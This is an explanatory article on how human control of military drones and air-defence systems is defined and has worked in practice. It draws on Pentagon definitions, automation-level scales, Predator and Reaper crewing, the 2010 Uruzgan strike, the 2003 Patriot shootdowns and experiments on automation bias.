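# Human control of military drones, from one operator per aircraft to autonomous teams

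## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that carries no crew. Armed forces use drones to watch, carry supplies and attack. Attack drones range from cheap quadcopters that blow up on their target to large aircraft that fire missiles and fly home. Most still have a remote operator who sees what the drone's camera sees and decides what to hit. The operator depends on a data link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries video one way and commands the other. An enemy can jam a radio link by flooding it with noise. Each drone also takes up somebody's attention. Because links break and operators are scarce, engineers have moved more of the work into onboard software.

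Much of the argument about military drones concerns how far the decision to attack has moved from humans to machines. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. So people classify these weapons by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

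### The official wording

The usual reference point is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. In its *Defense Primer* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, matches the directive's categories to the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

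A human is in the loop when the weapon can "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. A common example is a fire-and-forget missile. A pilot picks out an enemy tank, locks the missile on to it and fires, and the missile steers itself to the tank. This still counts as in the loop, even though nobody guides the missile in flight, because a person chose the target.

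A human is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets itself but an operator can "monitor and halt" the attack. Many warships carry such a weapon, a radar-guided gun like the American Phalanx, as a last defence against incoming missiles. When a missile is close to the ship, the crew have only seconds to respond. If someone had to approve each burst, the gun would often fire too late, so the crew switch it to automatic and watch.

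A human is out of the loop when the weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Examples are scarcer, and the Congressional Research Service does not regard such weapons as being in widespread development. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition.

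The phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" do not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition of the directive. They are a gloss on its categories, and one mismatch causes confusion. The directive's glossary counts a weapon with a supervising operator as a type of autonomous weapon, which puts the warship's gun and the Harpy in the same category, whereas the Congressional Research Service contrasts them. If an official promises never to field "autonomous weapons," it is therefore unclear whether the promise covers the gun.

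The 2023 edition has "operator" where the Congressional Research Service quotes "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human", but also that it defines an operator as a person, so this smaller discrepancy is harmless.

An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon *is intended to* engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on what the machine can do and the second on how its owners mean to use it, a single drone could plausibly meet both. Just Security similarly complains that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous solely through doctrine and policy.

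The categories rest mainly on the human's role in choosing and engaging targets, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, and don't measure how advanced the weapon is. The Harpy leaves the human out of the loop even though it only needs to home in on a radio signal, while a new drone with excellent image recognition keeps the human in if it circles until somebody presses a button. A simple landmine also goes off without anyone deciding that it should, but the Pentagon avoids that case by excluding mines from the directive.

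*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the 2012 version of the American definition as widely used in the international debate. In September 2026 a group of United Nations experts agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons that uses nearly the same test: whether the system can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists this characterisation among the good points of a watered-down report.

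### Automating the flight and automating the choice of target

Automation always applies to a particular function. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" that a human used to perform. A drone attack involves several such functions: launching the drone, navigating to the area, searching it, recognising what is there, deciding which object to attack, and releasing the weapon or diving. Engineers can automate any one of these without automating the others.

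A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself while a person still makes every decision about the use of force. The term "autonomous drone" in a brochure or headline may mean only this. Conversely, a pilot could fly a drone by hand to the edge of a battlefield and then switch on software that attacks any vehicle it recognises.

In the Department of Defense's glossary, a weapon with extensive automation still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target.

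Even that decision can be more limited than it sounds. The glossary includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The operator chooses the target by aiming and timing the shot so that the intended target will very probably be the only one in view when the missile's sensor turns on. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

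Just Security tests that boundary with a hypothetical case. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the software decides which tanks those are, even though the commander selected the original formation. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether the drones may do this.

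Real drones straddle the labels in similar ways:

- Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a one-way weapon that circles until it or its operator finds a target), could chase a selected target after losing the data link. Operators still piloted them for most of the flight and let go only for the final dive.
- In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The quadcopters carried software that could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by camera, and detonate on impact.
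- The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack. That puts the human in the loop, by choice of the people who designed and run the system.

The Altius hardware would allow either mode, and an outsider could not tell which one its owners use by inspecting the airframe.

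### Ten levels, and then four functions

Engineers had been working on finer distinctions long before anyone applied them to armed drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors. They considered fully autonomous robots beyond the technology of the day and favoured adding modest computer help while people kept the higher-level decisions. Their scale of ten levels describes how a human and a computer can share a decision. In paraphrase:

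1. The human does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts with no regard to the human.

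The loop phrases correspond roughly to this scale. Up to level 5 the human is in the loop and must approve every action. Level 6 is close to being on the loop, although a warship's gun gives its crew a way to stop it rather than a fixed veto period. From level 7 upwards the human is out of the loop and learns of the attack afterwards or never. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that an operator who does nothing permits the action instead of preventing it.

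A single number, like a single label, can hide differences between a drone's functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the scale by function in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, so that a designer can set the level separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying the decision out. For a drone, these correspond to sweeping an area with a camera, recognising a vehicle in the picture, choosing to attack it, and diving. A drone might be near the top of the scale for the camera work and the dive but at level 5 for the choice to attack. Averaging these into "level 8" would hide the level for that choice, which matters most to whoever is in the vehicle.

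Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the resulting jobs, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Researchers who study such jobs use "out of the loop" differently. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on sharing control between people and computers, it refers to the trouble operators have when automation has left them uninvolved. A supervisor with a working stop button may be on the loop in the Pentagon's sense but out of the loop in this one.

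### One drone and one truck in three modes

In a hypothetical case, a unit uses a loitering munition to attack an enemy anti-aircraft launcher, a truck with missile tubes on its back. The unit expects to find one somewhere in a wooded square ten kilometres on a side. The drone takes off, flies to the square and searches it with a camera, all without human help. After half an hour, the software matches a shape beside a forest track to its model of a launcher. Up to this point, the drone operates the same way whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

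With a human in the loop, a drone attacks only after an operator approves the target. If the target is a truck, for example, the drone keeps circling while the operator sees a box around the truck on a screen, zooms in, and perhaps asks whether any other vehicles are due on that track. The drone dives once the operator presses a button to approve the attack. If the operator is unsure or absent, the drone does not attack.

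With a human on the loop, the drone begins its attack as soon as it recognises the truck. The operator gets an alert and has fifteen seconds before impact to press an abort button. If the operator is away getting coffee, the drone hits the truck.

When the human is out of the loop, the operator cannot approve or stop individual attacks after launch. The operator's last decision, made at launch, is to set an area on the map, a time limit and a type of target, such as trucks. The operator may learn only later which truck the drone attacked and when.

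| Function | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and navigation | Software | Software | Software |
| Search and recognition | Software | Software | Software |
| Choice of this truck | Operator | Software | Software |
| Go-ahead for the attack | Operator, by approving | Software, unless the operator aborts | Software |
| Chance to stop it | Operator, by withholding approval | Operator, within fifteen seconds | Nobody |

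Suppose the truck is carrying drainage pipes. With a person in the loop, a mistaken identification kills the driver only if that person looks at the picture and agrees with it. A person on the loop has fifteen seconds to spot the pipes and stop the strike. With people out of the loop, the driver's life depends on the recognition software and on how carefully the unit drew its square.

The US military has begun to plan for the shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the military's revised targeting doctrine says that humans initiate actions in present systems, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be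 true, since the doctrine describes AI-initiated action as a future practice.

### Five questions to ask of any drone

A label leaves out much of what the driver of that truck would want to know. These questions recover more of it:

1. **Who chose the target?** A person may have picked one vehicle, or only a type of vehicle and a place to look. By the Pentagon's definition, naming a type does not amount to selecting a target.

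2. **Who authorised the attack?** This can be somebody other than the person who found the target. The timing matters as well, because an approval given at launch covers things that nobody has yet seen.

3. **Who could stop it?** A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong. The FAA's standard for civil systems calls for automation that keeps its user informed of its mode and intent and gives notice when it fails. Whether a supervisor had that information, and enough seconds to use it, bears on the dispute over "meaningful human control", a proposed standard whose content governments have not agreed.

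4. **How many drones did each person handle?** An operator who needs fifteen seconds to check a picture can check four in a minute. If ten drones each find something in the same minute, six pictures go unchecked. In the loop, those six drones wait. On the loop, they attack.

5. **What happened when the link failed?** A drone that was waiting for approval can circle, go home or crash. A drone whose operator had already selected the truck can finish the attack, and the human's choice still stands. But a supervised drone that loses its link has lost its supervisor, and unless its designers made it break off, it carries on with the human out of the loop.

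## Predator and Reaper, with one crew for each aircraft

The MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, kept a human in the loop because a pilot had to fire each missile. The American company General Atomics built both aircraft. The Predator entered service in the 1990s as an unarmed spy plane, and the US Air Force later gave it two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Reaper, operational since October 2007, can carry eight. Either aircraft can stay up for most of a day, far longer than one person can fly it effectively.

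### Two radio links and a delay

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet current as of January 2025, lists a basic crew of two: a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the weapons. They sit side by side in a ground control station. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, keeps them in touch with the intelligence agencies, often from the same room.

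Each flight needs a second crew near the runway to launch the aircraft over a direct radio link, which works only while the ground antenna has a clear line of sight to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, from 2009, puts the link's range at about 100 miles. After takeoff, a crew in the United States flies the mission by satellite, and the local crew takes the aircraft back for landing. This arrangement, which the Air Force calls remote split operations, lets a tired crew hand over to a rested one in mid-flight. It also cut the presence needed in the war zone to a third, according to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

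The satellite link delays both commands and video. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft through it, and the video takes as long to come back. Relays and video processing add more delay. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, a command takes 1.2 seconds to reach a Reaper. That is too long for someone trying to hold an aircraft steady over a runway, which is one reason for the local crew. The delay matters much less when the aircraft is circling at 20,000 feet on autopilot, although the crew's view of the ground is always slightly out of date.

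### From the video feed to the missile

Suppose a Predator is watching over a patrol in Afghanistan in about 2010, and its camera shows two men digging beside a road. They may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. A typical attack in support of ground troops went like this:

1. The sensor operator zooms in and the pilot reports the men by radio to a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist with the ground unit who directs aircraft on to targets. Intelligence analysts at another base watch the same video.
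2. The controller tells the ground force commander, who decides whether the men are a lawful target and whether to attack them.
3. The controller reads the crew the location and description of the target. The pilot repeats the key details, so that both know they mean the same two men.
4. The controller clears the pilot to fire.
5. The pilot fires. The sensor operator holds a laser on the target and the missile follows it. If a child walks into the picture, the sensor operator can still drag the laser, and the missile with it, on to empty ground.

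The commander, the controller and the pilot all had to agree to an attack, and the sensor operator had to carry it through. The analysts could object but had no vote. Many ground units could watch the video on portable terminals, and *RPA Vector* (2014), a long-range U.S. Air Force plan, reports that these terminals played a part in more than 1,000 weapon releases. The plan also mentions a recent improvement that let analysts at the intelligence centres speak to the crew, where before they had to type into a chat window.

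### The people behind one patrol

Two or three people in a control station operate each aircraft, but commanders usually want a drone overhead day and night. The Air Force calls this continuous coverage a combat air patrol, and it typically takes four aircraft, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a July 2009 briefing (Mathewson, 2009), lists ten pilots for each patrol, to cover every shift.

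Pilots were a small share of the people needed to run drone patrols. The 2009 Flight Plan called for about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 900 mission intelligence coordinators, 5,300 people to process and analyse the intelligence, and 5,500 maintainers. The goal was 50 Predator and Reaper patrols and three to nine by the Global Hawk, a large unarmed spy drone, which works out to 250 to 280 people per patrol. The 2014 plan called for 9,900 people by 2017 for 65 Predator and Reaper patrols, or about 150 per patrol. The two plans probably count support staff differently, so the range is only a rough guide.

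Even with these numbers, the crews were overworked. GAO (2014), the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that the Air Force had set its ratio of pilots to patrols too low because it had not counted some of the pilots' tasks. In 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reported that the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators and was trying to reduce burnout.

### When the link fails, or somebody else listens

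Satellite links drop out, so the crew gives the autopilot an emergency route in advance. If the aircraft stops receiving commands, it follows that route to a holding point or back towards its base, where the local crew can take control by direct radio. It does not attack on the way, because firing requires a command from the pilot.

This routine keeps the weapon under human control but abandons the mission, so an enemy who can jam the link can send the drone home without shooting at it. Few opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan could do this, and the Defense Science Board warned that most American experience with drones came from uncontested airspace. Ukrainian engineers later responded to jamming differently, with small first-person-view drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot has marked.

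Intercepting a drone's signals was easier than jamming them. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had captured live video from Predators with a $26 program made for downloading satellite broadcasts. They could not steer the aircraft, but a person who saw himself in the video would know to move.

The Air Force left some video feeds open because ground troops without security clearances might need them, according to findings of its Scientific Advisory Board reproduced in *U.S. Air Force Study Reports Vulnerabilities in Drone C2 Systems* (Carr, 2011). The board called eavesdropping on such links a known trick of "extremely low cost". It also warned that equipment for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available, and that an enemy who faked or hijacked a link could cause the loss of an aircraft.

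### One pilot for four Predators

Demand for patrols grew much faster than the supply of pilots. Predator and Reaper patrols grew by 660 per cent between 2004 and 2009, according to *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school. An obvious remedy was to give each pilot more aircraft, because a pilot watching a quiet compound for hours has little to do and could in principle watch four at once.

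In September 2005, Air Force testers in Nevada had one pilot control two Predators on the first two days and four on the next two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The system, Multi-Aircraft Control, flew its first mission over Iraq in March 2006. The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three circled near fixed sites, and each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. The test commander said the technology had impressed his pilots, and the squadron's operations director said it allowed more flights per pilot and per control station.

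Multi-aircraft control did not become the normal way to fly. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, called the continued use of one crew for each Predator "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). Two months later Mathewson's briefing set out a plan to revive the idea of multi-aircraft control. It compared drones to the cranes at a port where automation had reduced staffing from four operators per crane to one operator for six cranes. Fifty patrols needed 570 pilots under the current system. With multi-aircraft control they would need 250 by 2012, and 150 if software flew half of the patrols.

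McGrogan and Schneider tested whether a pilot could handle the workload. They listed a Predator pilot's tasks, scored each for mental effort, and simulated shifts, raising the workload score when tasks competed for the same attention. Predator pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard helped them check the model and set a threshold above which sustained workload would probably hurt a pilot's performance. A companion simulation estimated how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need if workload were not a limit.

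| Aircraft per pilot | Time overloaded, all aircraft on quiet surveillance | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 45% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 67% |

Even on easy shifts, giving each pilot a fourth aircraft saves few extra pilots and greatly increases overload. When one of the aircraft faced a sudden event, the overloaded share rose to 18 per cent with three aircraft and 29 per cent with four, and the researchers judged four aircraft unmanageable during the event itself. Communication was a large part of the problem. Pilots said that the radio calls and chat messages in a fast-moving operation were already overwhelming with one aircraft. Shift changes also took time, because the outgoing pilot has to brief the incoming one on each aircraft in turn. With four aircraft, those briefings took 40 per cent of the shift, up from 20 per cent.

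The model probably overstates the overload, since a real pilot lets a routine chat message wait, but it fits what happened. The Air Force never made the 2006 system standard, most likely because a quiet patrol can turn into an attack. The pilot then has to concentrate on that aircraft, and nobody gives the other three their full attention. The design also reduced only the number of pilots. They were about a ninth of the people in the 2009 plan, so halving their number would have cut the total by roughly a twentieth.

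A later system, described by the trade news site UAS Vision, lets one pilot fly several Reapers but hands an aircraft to a dedicated crew when it has to strike. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) reports that a single special operations crew controlled three Reapers at once in December 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this lasted about 30 minutes and consisted of basic manoeuvres, while ordinary control stations handled take-off and landing. The Air Force's fact sheet of January 2025 still lists a pilot and a sensor operator as the Reaper's crew, unchanged since the Nevada tests twenty years earlier. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run effectively. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pushed it much further in its OFFSET trials, with one commander and a hundred robots.

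### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

An attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, is hard to reconcile with the belief that a human in the loop will catch mistakes. People often use that belief to defend the high cost of having one crew per aircraft.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters carried American special forces on an operation with an AC-130 gunship as escort, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The American and Afghan troops were near the village of Khod when three vehicles appeared some miles away. A Predator flown from Nevada followed the vehicles. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that at 5:31 the gunship's commander warned that he had fuel for only about five more minutes overhead, and the troops came to depend heavily on the Predator's camera.

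The vehicles were carrying about 30 civilians. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says that the special forces mistook the passengers for Taliban fighters trying to outflank them. The ground commander ordered an attack. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that army helicopters, not the Predator, carried it out with missiles and rockets. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

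Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official inquiry, blamed both the Predator crew and the command posts above the ground commander. He found that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also found that the command posts failed to give the ground commander "the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a hostile threat", as quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *U.S. drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

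Analysts in Florida were watching the same video as the crew in Nevada and reported seeing children. Crew members disputed the sighting, according to a transcript of their conversation that became public in 2011.

Several people watched the convoy for hours, and a commander gave the order. Software didn't choose the target, and there was no fifteen-second countdown. By the Pentagon's definitions, a human was as firmly in the loop as possible. The mistake came before the order, in interpreting the picture, a step that Parasuraman and colleagues separate from the decision to act. The commander did make the decision, but he relied on a description from people who had come to expect an attack. More people in the chain help only if they look at the picture themselves, or if somebody listens when one of them objects.

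A single attack cannot show how often crews make this mistake, or whether software would make it less often, but it does show that human approval doesn't always prevent it. The remedies focused on personnel. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*, an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, mentions four career-damaging reprimands. McChrystal also ordered a review of training and asked the Air Force to investigate its crew's actions.

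## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where supervisors did not stop the error

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is an American air-defence missile system, not a drone, but the shootdowns are relevant here because official inquiries documented how the people supervising the system failed to prevent them. A Patriot crew may have a minute to interpret a symbol that software has assigned to a radar track, whereas the drone crew at Uruzgan had hours of video to interpret.

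A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its software classifies each tracked object partly by how it moves and whether it answers a coded radio challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

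### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The strike killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the battery's crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's signal. The track was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The track met all the software's criteria. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

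There was a lot that the crew did not know:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know about it either.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of who was flying where. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means isolation from headquarters and not a weapon that picks its own targets.
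- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

The ministry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft changed course. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. US Central Command ran its own investigation and found no negligence. It decided that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

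### The F/A-18, 2 April

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it fired at anything else. Hawley says they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile, which its crew concluded was heading for them. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

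There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, explains that pulses from Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks", when the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The same fault had probably produced both reports, although the second seemed to confirm the first independently.

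According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found an F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

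According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This may be the same order, described by its effect instead of its intention. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Neither account gives the number of seconds the director had.

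### Approval or veto

Hawley's account shows that the batteries were in automatic mode when the F/A-18 was shot down, so a human had to intervene to prevent the shot. The standby order was supposed to add a human approval, but it worked only if the person giving the approval remembered how the mode switch was set.

It is harder to tell which mode the Patriot was in when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it writes that the crew "launched" the missile and had a minute to decide whether to engage, and it finds that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. These details suggest semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if the crew acts. Hawley, however, traces both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode and writes that the standby order let the system "remain" in it. The Defense Science Board (2005), whose full report is classified,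 calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" in its public summary, without distinguishing between the two cases.

So the F/A-18 shootdown was a failed veto, and the Tornado shootdown could have been either a failed veto or a mistaken approval. If the crew did approve it, their approval added little, because they had almost nothing to check the classification against.

### Why the crews trusted the software

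The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

Apart from the enemy missiles, nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot wrongly fired on two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. But it made only eleven engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them were against its own side. The 18 per cent figure is the relevant one for a crew member looking at a hostile symbol, but long experience of a system that is almost never wrong leads the crew to expect far fewer errors.

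Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because those engagements were too fast and complicated to run by hand. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident and then reduced the experience and training of its crews.

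Ding notes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. Pilots knew something was wrong because Patriot radars kept locking on to their aircraft. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence. A specialist on the Army's investigation told him in the mid-2000s that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

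### Boredom and lost skill

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After leading the laboratory's study of the shootdowns, Hawley answered that you mostly can't. Staying alert for long periods when nothing happens is hard mental work, and people do it badly. Each quiet day also gives them another reason to believe the system is always right, so they stop making checks they would otherwise have made.

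A person who has only been monitoring is slower to notice when something goes wrong, and then has to work out what is happening before they can judge what to do. Psychologists call this being "out of the loop."

Operators also lose skill, though more slowly. Those who rarely run an engagement themselves get worse at it, as airline pilots do when they rely too heavily on autopilot. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which a human is really needed are difficult to rehearse. Automation can therefore increase the training a job requires, although armies often buy it hoping to reduce training. Hawley notes that the law has long required human control over such systems, but that in practice this may mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

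### How long a veto takes

A supervisor who wants to stop an attack has to notice it, judge whether it is a mistake, and act. The veto works only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until it is too late to stop.

A hypothetical operator in automatic mode has the same one minute as the Tornado crew. If she needs five seconds to notice the new symbol, thirty to judge it and five to halt the engagement, she has twenty seconds to spare. But judging includes getting the necessary information. If she has to ask headquarters through another battery's radio and the answer takes fifty seconds, the total rises to sixty and she is too late. If she skips the call, she can act in time but may have no grounds for a veto.

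Suppose that ten symbols appear together, each a minute from the point of no return. The supervisor notices them all within five seconds and judges them one after another. She needs another five seconds at the end to stop the last one, which leaves a little under fifty seconds to judge all ten, even if the first nine are real missiles that she can leave alone.

| Seconds to judge each track | Tracks judged in time, out of ten |
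|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |

If one of ten tracks is a friendly aircraft and the supervisor cannot tell which to check first, she has a 30 per cent chance of reaching it in time at fifteen seconds a track. A display could list doubtful tracks first, but only if the software can identify them. The Tornado's track met every criterion, so the software would probably not have marked it as doubtful.

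The same ten symbols would be manageable if they came a minute apart, so whether a veto is possible depends on the workload in the busiest minute more than on the average. A commander with a hundred robots, as in DARPA's OFFSET trials, could face a much longer queue.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot would hold its fire on the tracks the operator did not reach. If those were ballistic missiles, up to nine would get through. So Hawley, despite his criticism, still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack. He warns that operators who trust the software too little can also lose such a battle.

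### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The shootdowns look like examples, but two accidents cannot show how common it is, or whether the same crews would have deferred as readily to a human colleague.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers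 randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder, and slightly more often when the source was said to be well tested. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

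These figures measure reliance more than bias, since they count a switch whether the advice was right or wrong. The participants also got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50. Someone who is guessing may be sensible to take advice.

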